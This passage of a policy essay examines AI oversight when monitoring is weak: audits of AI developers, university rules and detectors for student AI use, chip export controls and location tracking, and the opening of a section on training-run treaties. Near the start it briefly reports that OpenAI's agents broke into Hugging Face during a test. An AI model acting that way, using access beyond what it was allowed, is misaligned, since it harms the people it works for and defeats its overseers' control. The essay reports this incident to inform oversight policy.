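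Brundage and colleagues want auditors to evaluate a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards and to verify the developer's claims about its safety and security. Both tasks require deep, secure access to the company's private information. A New York bias audit involves little of this, since an auditor can complete it with a spreadsheet of applicants and results.

Outside organizations were doing some of this work in 2026. Public institutes tested models that companies chose to submit. Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research ran evaluations, and in August METR published what it called a brief independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved and reasoned in the Hugging Face break-in. Large consultancies have also become involved. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) includes among its recent examples Anthropic's partnership with Accenture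 on "embedded evaluation," announced in September.

How much an outside auditor can discover depends on the access the company allows. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests to a model and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain the limits of this in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. If a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, a black-box auditor can't easily tell whether it could. An auditor with white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal parameters, can retrain a copy to stop refusing and then ask again. Training data, internal test results and staff interviews can reveal problems that neither kind of access would.

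In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. Outside evaluators often get too little of all three. A shortage of one can make the others less useful. For example, an evaluator with a model's full parameters but only a week to study them may learn less than one with ordinary access and two months.

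An audit's timing matters as well as its length. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing a model shortly before release comes too late for risks that arise while the company uses it internally. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any release audit would have been due.

Embedded evaluation could help with both problems, because an assessor working inside a company could presumably follow a model through its development. Companies worry that such access would expose trade secrets or make the model easier to steal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a possible answer, the Five Safes, which statistical agencies use to let outside researchers study confidential records. The agencies approve the project, vet the people, limit the data, provide a secure place to work and check the results before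 anything leaves.

If an AI company performed that last check itself, it could suppress bad news. Reuters reported in October 2026 on a dispute over what independent reviews of AI would make public. New York's experience suggests the risk is serious, since employers there could pay for an audit and withhold it if they disliked the result. A developer with the same choice would presumably publish only its good audits, and readers would overestimate how safe its models are.

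The audit rules can also leave too much to the auditor. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur observe that New York's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore examine the same model and reach different conclusions, and a client who can choose between them will tend to hire the more lenient one.

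### Licensed private verifiers

Some reformers want governments to license the auditors. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would supervise a small number of private regulators instead of every AI system, and it could revoke the license of any that failed.

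California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill of July 2026, has "Independent Evaluation" in its full title.

One objection is that companies will capture auditors they choose and pay, and Gujarat's old system strongly supports it. Auditors there needed the regulator's approval but still reported most offending plants as clean, so a license alone is weak protection. SB 813 could make capture more likely, because a developer would pay more for a lenient certificate that also shielded it in court.

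The same experiment shows that the problem can be greatly reduced while keeping private auditors. A licensing scheme for AI could pay verifiers from a common fund that developers contribute to, assign them at random, and have someone else repeat a sample of their tests. Suppose reporting a failure would lose a verifier a contract worth $100,000 a year. If the government re-checks one report in five and always detects a false one when it does, the penalty for lying must exceed $500,000 to make honesty the better choice. Losing its license could easily cost a verifier that much.

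Random assignment would be harder for AI than for factories. Few organizations can test the most capable models, and some have staff who used to work for the developers. If only four verifiers qualify, each will assess the same companies repeatedly and may hope for consulting work or jobs from them later. Banning such work for a few years would help, but fewer people would then be willing to be verifiers.

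Auditors can depend on AI companies for access as well as money. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. A group that needs permission to examine a company's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it isn't paid. A legal right of access would remove that reason, and it would matter as much for a nonprofit as for a commercial auditor.

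Re-checks also require somebody in government who can repeat a difficult test and recognize a false report. Private verifiers can reduce the number of such people a government needs, since it would repeat a fifth of the audits rather than perform them all. DCWP's review of published audits shows how much a weak public re-checker can miss. For the most capable models, the re-checker would also need a legal right to access them. Among the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU's AI Office could insist on access.

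## University assessment: permission where a ban cannot be checked

Universities regulate students much as governments regulate companies, by setting rules, looking for breaches and punishing them. But a student who has a chatbot write an essay at home may leave no evidence except the essay, whereas an employer that hides its hiring software still leaves records with a vendor. Several universities banned ChatGPT soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022. Some then lifted their bans while they still had no reliable way to catch offenders, which is the opposite of what the descriptive claim predicts.

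### The bans of 2023 and their withdrawal

In January 2023 Sciences Po, in Paris, forbade students to use AI tools for written work or presentations without "transparent referencing," except in supervised course exercises. Offenders risked exclusion from all French higher education. The university didn't specify how it would track use, according to Reuters' *Top French university bans use of ChatGPT to prevent plagiarism* (2023).

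The University of Hong Kong (HKU) followed in February. *About ChatGPT*, Holliday's message to staff and students, barred AI tools from all classwork, coursework and assessment unless an instructor gave written permission. A teacher who suspected a student of using AI could question the student or set an extra oral or supervised exam. These are good checks, but they start only once someone is suspicious. Chow reports in *Universities afraid to embrace ChatGPT have missed the point of education* that he asked a professor how HKU meant to enforce the ban and didn't get a direct answer.

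HKU dropped the ban within six months. It gave students free access to AI tools, told teachers to explain how to declare and cite them, and encouraged device-free and oral exams (University of Hong Kong, *HKU introduces new policy to fully integrate GenAI in Teaching and Learning*, 2023). Holliday said that in February HKU couldn't guarantee all students equal access and wasn't sure how to keep exams safe and fair (The Standard, *HKU makes U turn to allow ChatGPT use*). He didn't mention failed detection, so HKU is weak evidence that universities dropped bans because they couldn't enforce them. The new duty to declare AI use was hardly easier to check than the ban.

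The University of Sydney is a much clearer case. In 2024 its students could use AI for assignments only if the teacher expressly allowed it. The university's *TL;DR* estimates that only about 15 percent of its 30,000 assessments that year were secure, and that teachers forbade AI in about 75 percent of the others. Teachers therefore banned AI in roughly 19,000 assessments where nobody could reliably check compliance. In November 2024 the university announced that it would reverse the default. Adam Bridgeman, a senior academic there, said a blanket ban was "not practical, enforceable or desirable" (University of Sydney (2024)).

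### What markers and software notice

The best-known test of whether markers notice AI took place at the University of Reading in summer 2023. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, used 33 fake student accounts to submit 63 sets of answers generated by OpenAI's GPT-4 for take-home exams in five psychology modules. They used standard prompts and did not edit the answers except to remove stray reference lists. The fake submissions made up about 5 percent of all submissions in each module. Markers did not know about the study, but the university forbade AI and had told them to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true.

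The markers flagged four of the 63 for suspected misconduct of any kind, so 94 percent went undetected. Only two of the four flags mentioned AI. On average, the AI's grades were about half a degree class, or roughly five percentage points, higher than real students' grades. The AI did worse than most students in the final-year module, but that result is based on three essays.

These findings are now dated. The marking systems had no AI detector, and the detectors of the time were poor anyway. OpenAI withdrew its own, which had recognized only 26 percent of AI-written text. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6 percent. The paper warns that these results may not apply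 to current detectors.

Newer detectors flag human writing as AI-generated much less often. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 academic abstracts and on versions that an AI model had rewritten.

| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
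| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| Abstracts polished by AI | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| New abstracts written by AI from the article | 97% | 84–85% |
| AI versions after a disguising tool rewrote them | 2–3% | 4% |

The flags on recent originals may be correct, since some researchers probably used AI. The last row matters most for a university, because a student who wants to cheat can use a disguising tool too. Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing is riskier for a student than disguised cheating. They may overstate the danger to honest students, because their "polishing" prompt asked for a rewrite that sounded more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. They also tested abstracts rather than student essays.

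A study of real applicants suggests that many people don't try to disguise AI-written text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) reports the results of running GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. GPTZero flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT. In 2025 it flagged at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 56 percent of applicants, all of whom had signed a statement that they hadn't used AI. The study found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often.

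The program could therefore have detected a great deal of prohibited AI use, but it never ran its applicants' essays through a detector. "Impossible to detect" overstates the difficulty in such cases. A university can find careless users with little effort, but it will miss careful ones and may have trouble proving a case against either group.

### Why a flag is poor proof

Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays and AI wrote 100 of them. A detector catches half of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. This leads to 95 accusations, 45 of them false, and 50 AI-written essays go undetected.

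If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of human essays, closer to the recent results on text that predates ChatGPT, about 5 of 55 accusations would be false. But at the original 5 percent rate, if all 100 cheating students disguised their essays and the detector caught only four, 45 of 49 accusations would be false.

The rule also affects the error rate. Suppose the university allows students to polish their own writing with AI, and 200 of the 900 honest students do so. If the detector flags half of the polished essays and 5 percent of the other 700, it flags 135 innocent students along with the 50 guilty ones. Under a total ban, the 100 flags on polished essays would be correct.

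Detectors thus help universities find AI use much more than they help them prove it. In an ordinary plagiarism case, the university can show a panel the source that the student copied. An AI detector gives it only a score, which the student can dispute. A teacher could treat the score as a reason to question the student, as HKU's interim policy allowed, and an innocent student would then spend an afternoon answering questions instead of losing a degree. This approach would still miss the essays disguised to avoid detection.

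### Why a ban loses its advantage

Nobody can see a student using AI at home, and the marker sees only the finished essay, whether the rule is "no AI" or "AI for grammar only." A ban on AI therefore lacks the advantage claimed for banning Sunday liquor sales, which was that anyone can see an open shop. It is slightly easier to enforce against careless students, because any trace of AI counts as a breach, but it has almost no advantage against students who disguise their text. Unsupervised coursework falls into the range in which nobody can enforce either rule.

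An unenforced ban can also hurt the students who obey it. At Reading, the AI's answers would have pushed honest students down the rankings. In the American admissions study, the staff seem to have enforced the ban informally. After allowing for other differences between applicants, each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower. In a separate experiment, admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they thought AI had written, but they were only moderately good at telling which ones were. Of the essays they suspected, the detector classified about a third as human, in a sample that was half AI-written. An applicant who lost a place over such a suspicion would have had no hearing.

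In September 2025, Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, published guidance that largely abandons detection. In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) write that detecting AI use with certainty is "all but impossible". They write that a university can instead permit AI, set tasks where AI makes no difference to what the student has to show, or supervise the student directly. They warn that permitting any AI use in an unsupervised task usually means permitting it for the whole task, so a rule such as "editing only" does little to limit AI use.

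The guidance isn't binding, but it rests on a binding standard that requires Australian universities to ensure graduates have demonstrated what their course was supposed to teach. A university can meet this standard without knowing who used AI on which essay, provided it watches each student demonstrate that learning at some point.

### Sydney's secure and open assessments

Sydney has organized its assessments around this idea since the second half of 2025. Secure assessments, such as exams, oral tests and observed clinical work, take place in person under supervision, and the examiner decides whether students may use AI. All other assessments are open, and teachers may not restrict AI in them (University of Sydney's *The Sydney Assessment Framework*). A student might prepare a presentation with AI as an open task and then answer questions about it live as a secure one.

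Because supervision is expensive and intrusive, the university wants to plan secure assessments across a whole degree instead of adding one to every course. TEQSA's guidance describes this as one of three workable approaches. The others are to secure at least one task in every course, which is quicker to introduce but depends on dozens of teachers each doing it correctly, and to mix the two. Danny Liu, a Sydney professor who defends the university's policy, helped write the guidance, so the agreement between Sydney and the guidance is not independent support for either.

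The University of Sydney allows AI in take-home work, where it can't monitor use, and controls it in supervised assessments. This is the reverse of "permit only what you can verify", which would have meant forbidding AI in take-home work. But Sydney also stopped treating unsupervised work as proof of ability. It now verifies whether students can do the work rather than how they wrote the essay.

Few regulators have that option. The main public harm from a ghostwritten essay is that someone gets a degree without the skills it certifies, and the university controls who gets the degree. A regulator of undressing tools has no later check that could undo the harm of a fake picture.

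### Whether students still learn

The main objection is that universities that permit AI give up on learning. Writing an essay is supposed to teach a student to read, argue and revise, and a student who has AI write it may learn none of these. A ban might persuade some students to do the work even if nobody checks.

Liu and Bridgeman, in *Why banning the banning of AI in assessment*, reply that supervised assessments will reveal which students chose not to learn. They think teachers should measure learning instead of policing cheating, and they call restrictions on unsupervised work "transparently futile." The admissions study partly supports them, since most applicants in 2025 ignored an explicit ban they had signed.

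Their reply depends on the quality of the supervised assessments, and on their timing. A student who delegates essays to AI for three years and then fails a final exam learns of the problem too late. The University of Sydney's *Education in the age of AI*, a policy paper from August 2026, accepts that students may do well on AI-supported tasks without developing the underlying ability, and proposes secure checks at several points during a degree as well as at graduation. Some skills are also hard to test under supervision. Sydney classes the dissertation as open work, and an hour of questions can show whether a student understands their dissertation but not whether they could have researched and written it.

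When universities rely on fewer checks, each one also matters more. At the University of New South Wales, a student who fails the only secure assessment of a required outcome fails the course, according to the university's *Assessment and Progression Policy Information Sheet*. Lodge and colleagues worry that universities will fall back on timed exams, which can be unfair to some students and test a narrow range of skills.

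There is little evidence yet on whether students learn more or less under Sydney's system than they did under the ban. Most of the 2026 evidence concerns the strain of introducing such systems. *为防AI作弊，澳大利亚高校重新拥抱口试和线下考试* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Guardian, describes complaints at the Australian National University, which was consulting on a similar division. One teacher said staff had too little training and support, and another feared the changes would harm disabled students and those who care for relatives. At the University of Queensland, which introduced a secure assessment policy in 2026, students objected to oral exams at night and on weekends.

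School authorities in New South Wales have reduced the share of assessment they can't supervise. Their new rule allows at most one take-home task in the school-based part of the final school certificate, worth no more than 15 percent of it (NSW Department of Education's *New rules for schools on AI in take-home HSC assessments* (2026)).

All of these plans assume that someone can watch the room. England's exams regulator warned in June 2026 that wearable devices create problems that traditional supervision was never designed to handle, according to *Smart glasses could drive next wave of exam cheating, UK watchdog warns* (The News International, 2026). *As AI glasses get harder to detect, universities scramble* (Jung, 2026) reports that South Korean universities were rewriting their exam rules by August after several cases of cheating with AI glasses. Supervisors can inspect glasses at the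 door of an exam room, which they can't do when students work at home. But inspection takes time, and many students need their glasses to read the exam.

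## Chip exports and compute reporting

Governments can monitor the development of the largest AI models more easily than they can monitor how people use AI. A company that trains one of these models needs a building full of specialized chips and as much electricity as a town, while a student can hide a chatbot in a pair of glasses. The United States also controls where the most advanced chips may go, and supporters of chip tracking there argue that better monitoring would let the government permit more exports.

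### How many chips a large training run needs

Several laws use 10²⁶ operations as the mark of a very large training run. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second but averages 40 percent of that speed, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it completes

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations.

Dividing 10²⁶ by this figure gives about 32,000 chips. If each costs $40,000, including its share of the server, the hardware costs about $1.3 billion. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site needs about 45 megawatts.

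To assemble that much hardware, a company has to deal with a chip designer, a builder, a power utility and usually lenders, all of which keep records the company doesn't control. Someone who types a harmful request into a finished model creates no such records.

Counting chips also gives an upper limit on how much computation a site could have done. An inspector who finds 10,000 of these chips knows, without reading any code, that the site couldn't have reached 10²⁶ operations in 90 days even at full speed. Proposals for an international limit on large training runs rely on the same reasoning.

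With chips four times as fast, the company would need about 8,000 for the same run, or about 2,000 if it also took a year instead of 90 days. Reaching the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ in 90 days would take about 3,200 of the original chips.

### What the reporting rules collect

Few laws actually require a company to report a training run.

| Rule | Threshold | What the authority receives | Status in early December 2026 |
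|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Reports of serious safety incidents and, from the larger companies, summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Safety incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement from large developers | Due to start on January 1, 2027 |
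| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | Training plans, security measures, safety test results and large chip clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |

In California, the compute threshold determines which companies have duties, but a company can cross it without telling the state that training has begun. The EU, by contrast, requires companies to report each model that crosses its threshold.

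The 2023 order required more than any current rule does, but its thresholds were poorly matched. It required companies to report clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which would take 100,000 of the chips in the example. A company with 32,000 chips could therefore carry out a reportable training run on a cluster it didn't have to report. In 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed identity checks on the foreign customers of American cloud companies and quarterly reports on training. Neither proposal was final when the order was revoked, and no federal requirement to report training runs appears to have replaced it.

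A notice gives a regulator a company's name, the approximate size of a training run and a date. If the European Commission hears in January that a company will pass 10²⁵ operations in March, it knows whom to ask about safety tests and when. As with the image generator, the notice doesn't show what the model is for or how it will later be used.

Compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. A company can also train a small model on a large one's answers, using a fraction of the compute. A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would then have to review notices from many companies whose models pose little danger.

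### The two export rules of 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips. A license requirement can amount to a permission or a ban, depending on how the agency treats applications. Applicants should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial," but they have a chance under case-by-case review if they meet the conditions.

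In January 2026 the Bureau moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. Faster chips stayed under the stricter policy. According to the Federal Register (2026), an exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- an independent American laboratory will confirm the chips' performance before they leave
- shipments to China and Macau won't exceed half of what American customers receive of the same product
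- the sales won't delay American orders
- the buyer will screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely

The laboratory test independently verifies how fast the chips are. The lab can't have a financial interest in any party to the sale, and it chooses which chips from a batch to test. But the test doesn't cover the conditions on use, which depend on the buyer's screening and the exporter's paperwork. The Bureau expected about 100 more applications a year. A small agency can read that many, but following the chips into Chinese data centers would be harder.

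Under the rule, a Chinese company could get a case-by-case review if it applied for H200s for a data center in Shanghai, but it still faced presumed denial if it wanted the same chips for a site in Malaysia. American officials would presumably find the Malaysian site easier to visit, so if weak monitoring had driven the policy, the stricter treatment should have applied in Shanghai. The Bureau cited the national security benefit of American leadership in AI as its reason.

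A second rule took effect on November 19 and tightened the controls. It requires a license for chips going to any data center worldwide that the seller knows will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American and the exporter reports the sale.

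Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score on this measure is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. If the chips in the example use 16-bit numbers, each scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so 750 of them, about a fortieth of the cluster needed for the 10²⁶ run, reach the threshold.

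A Chinese lab might respond by renting slightly fewer than 750 chips at each of 43 data centers, but the rule adds up the chips at sites whose operators have linked them to work as one. Unlinked sites are poorly suited to training a single large model, though they can still be used to answer users' questions. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis, however, expects Chinese labs to train models at home and run the finished ones overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

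### What cloud providers have to find out

The November rule moves part of the monitoring from the border to the data center. Customs officers can inspect a shipment once, but an operator may start serving a Chinese customer years after the chips arrive, and would then need a license. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions.

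Operators and chip sellers must therefore investigate who their customers are, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. Suppose a Beijing lab sets up a subsidiary in Singapore, which rents 2,000 chips in Malaysia. The rule applies because the subsidiary's parent is Chinese, and a search of the company register may be enough to identify the parent. If the lab instead rents the chips through a reseller with no formal connection to it, the operator will see an ordinary Singaporean customer. The operator would have to ask whom the reseller serves, and the reseller could lie.

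The license requirement depends on the seller's "knowledge." US export law partly prevents sellers from avoiding the requirement by not asking questions. It treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and the new rule expressly requires due diligence.

The rule is harder to monitor because it exempts "commercial recommender systems," such as the software that chooses products for an online shop. A Chinese retailer may rent 5,000 chips for recommendations without a license but needs one to train a general-purpose model on them. Enforcing this distinction requires finding out how the chips are being used, which hardware controls were supposed to make unnecessary. The Bureau exempted these systems because it considers them less dangerous. In the economic model's terms, it accepted a higher finding cost to keep some lawful use.

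Officials came close to giving weak monitoring as their reason for the five-country requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to an "unacceptable risk of diversion," meaning that buyers might pass the chips on to China. Diversion is a risk only where nobody is likely to notice or stop it, so the phrase is partly a judgment about monitoring. But the Bureau does not present it as an admission that its own inspectors can't cope, and it threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

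The exemption for American companies fits the descriptive claim better than any other part of the rule. The same chip can go to the same Malaysian industrial park without a license if the owner is American and the exporter reports the export. The US government can subpoena and fine an American parent company, so it has more enforcement capacity over that buyer than over a local one. The exemption also favors American cloud companies over their competitors, so commercial interest would explain it equally well.

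Politics also affected the timing. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule arrived amid predictions of intense congressional oversight. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. The officials who would have to monitor compliance apparently did not choose the policy.

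### How much gets through

The Bureau has few people to look for smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security reported in 2025 that a single export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia, which includes four of the five newly restricted countries. As a result, the Bureau "has no idea which chips to target for their investigations," according to the policy researcher Tim Fist, quoted by TechSpot.

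Estimates of smuggling vary widely. The same think tank estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, that would be about 1.1 million chips, enough to do more than 30 of the example's training runs at once. Newer chips draw more power, so the true number could be much lower. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in 2025 that there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*.

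Criminal cases give a minimum estimate of chip smuggling. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that in March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China. At $40,000 a chip, that would be about 62,000 chips, almost twice the number needed for the 10²⁶ run. If the charges are right, one group of smugglers could have supplied a leading lab, which makes Huang's denial hard to accept.

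The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which passed the Senate unanimously in May 2026, would pay whistleblowers who tell the Bureau about illegal exports, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). Such bounties, which Glaeser and Shleifer also considered, are well suited to detecting smuggling because a freight agent or warehouse manager may know about a shipment that no inspector would find.

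More tips would help only if officials acted on them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation in Singapore into the diversion of Nvidia chips. If they did, a shortage of inspectors may have had little to do with it, since a government that wants chip sales has a reason to choose to enforce its export rules weakly.

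### Finding a chip by timing its answer

Location verification would reduce the Bureau's dependence on inspectors and informers. The most discussed method measures how quickly a chip answers a message:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the answer took.
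4. The time gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip's reply to a server arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going in each direction, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take detours and equipment adds delay. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than the cable allows. A radio link could carry the signal at up to 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would set the maximum distance at 1,500 kilometers.

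Whether a chip's response time can show that it is outside mainland China depends on where the server is. Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometers from the nearest large Chinese city, so a 10-millisecond response to a server there would rule out mainland China. Hanoi is about 130 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a response within about 1.3 milliseconds. Using several servers can narrow the area further, because each response time sets a maximum distance from that server and the chip must be within all of these limits.

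A location test shows that the device holding a chip's secret key was within a certain area at that moment. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave a small device in Singapore to respond to the test while the chip ran in Shenzhen. That would take considerable skill for each chip, so it is probably a smaller problem than chips that don't respond at all. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips and 2 percent are usually off, broken or in storage. If someone steals 100, the number that don't respond rises from 200 to 300. The increase gives the regulator some evidence of a problem, but someone still has to visit and count the chips.

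Location checks also can't detect the remote access that the November rule addresses. A chip in Malaysia will correctly report its location while a lab in Beijing rents it over the internet. Location checks would make smuggling harder, but detecting remote access would still depend on the customer checks.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exporters to use some method of showing that advanced chips haven't gone to prohibited destinations. Members introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the act would be included in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Negotiators had not settled the final text at the start of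 December.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) is less demanding than its supporters' talk of tracking suggests. The Commerce Department could choose among options that include timed signals to a trusted server, periodic audits at the buyer's site, and periodic certifications by an American company that has continuous control of the chips. If the department settled for these companies' own certifications, it would satisfy the bill without gaining much monitoring capacity.

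Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds further weaknesses in the version of the bill that the committee passed. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, but random ones would be better because a data center operator who knows the date can move the chips beforehand. The committee also extended the deadline for the basic requirement from 180 days after enactment to a year. A requirement for stronger mechanisms might not follow for four years, since the department would have two years to study them and two more to act. Rehman also wants the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which the bill leaves optional. Such a record would improve the Bureau's monitoring capacity more than any single check, because officials could compare sales, locations and customers.

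In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, which rests on his memory of the conversations. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

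Nvidia's products make his account more believable. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could show which country the chips are in. Nvidia had earlier said that it couldn't track its products after selling them. But the tool is for honest customers managing their own equipment, and a smuggler could presumably decline to use it. Regulators need a check that the chip's owner can't switch off without anyone noticing.

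The security objection deserves more weight. A channel that lets an outsider query a chip might also let an attacker in, and foreign buyers may fear that Washington could use it to spy on them or shut their chips down. Supporters reply that timed signals need only a software update, reveal only an approximate location, and run over connections that data centers already use to manage their chips. The bill also says that it doesn't require a kill switch. But buyers who worry that tracking will lead to remote control can point to the plans of the bill's sponsor, Foster, who told MIT Technology Review that he will propose a stricter bill next year. That bill would require advanced chips to have a license to operate, which would be verified before they could connect.

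Some industry groups fear that tracking would hurt American sales abroad, but companies that signed a June 2026 letter supporting the bill strongly reject this. Sending the signals should cost little compared with a $40,000 chip. The larger expense is investigating chips that fail to respond, and most of that would fall on the Bureau and honest customers. The alternative also has a cost. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the November rule, although some of it may go ahead once licenses arrive.

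### Whether better monitoring has opened any market

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that better monitoring would allow more exports. They say tracking would let American companies sell to countries like Malaysia and Indonesia without fear that the chips would end up in China. Without tracking, they say, the Bureau must either restrict sales broadly or accept smuggling.

In an October 2025 letter, the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) suggested testing anti-diversion software on chips sent to Malaysia and giving shipments with such software faster customs clearance. It also credited Malaysian officials with cracking down on diversion. But thirteen months later, the Bureau introduced a license requirement for five countries, including Malaysia. The rule exempts buyers based on their nationality and reporting, and its main provisions offer no general exemption for chips whose location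 can be verified.

The earlier AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have connected supervision with permission more directly. It included license exceptions and an easier route for "validated" data centers, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally rescinded it.

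The Gulf states are the closest example of monitoring helping to open a market. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Each allotment would be large enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The approvals also followed months of diplomacy and promises of investment, so the requirements may have made a political decision easier to defend rather than prompted it.

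The January rule permitted chip sales to China with an independent test, but laboratories could already measure a chip's speed when the Bureau was refusing those sales. The government had changed its mind about whether China should have the chips, though no better way to monitor them had appeared. Even the bill's sponsors don't expect tracking to settle the matter on its own. In a later letter, Senator Cotton's office described export enforcement as notoriously difficult and conceded that no tool is foolproof. A government can treat an imperfect check as sufficient if it wants to sell, or cite the chips that didn't respond as a reason to refuse.

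## An international limit on large training runs

The US government can block chip sales to a Chinese lab, but it can't forbid China to train a large model on chips that China already has. A global limit would need a treaty, which would bind only the governments that accept it and its inspections. New Orleans could ban police face recognition before working out how to check compliance, but rival governments that can't check on each other have usually not agreed to any limit.

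### Why rivals so rarely limit their weapons

An arms race costs both sides money that a mutual limit would save. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find that fear of cheating only partly explains why countries don't agree on one, because a country could prove its good behavior by letting inspectors in. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. A deal therefore has to be transparent enough that cheating would probably be detected, but not so transparent that the inspecting side gains by exploiting what it sees. For many weapons, no level of inspection achieves both.

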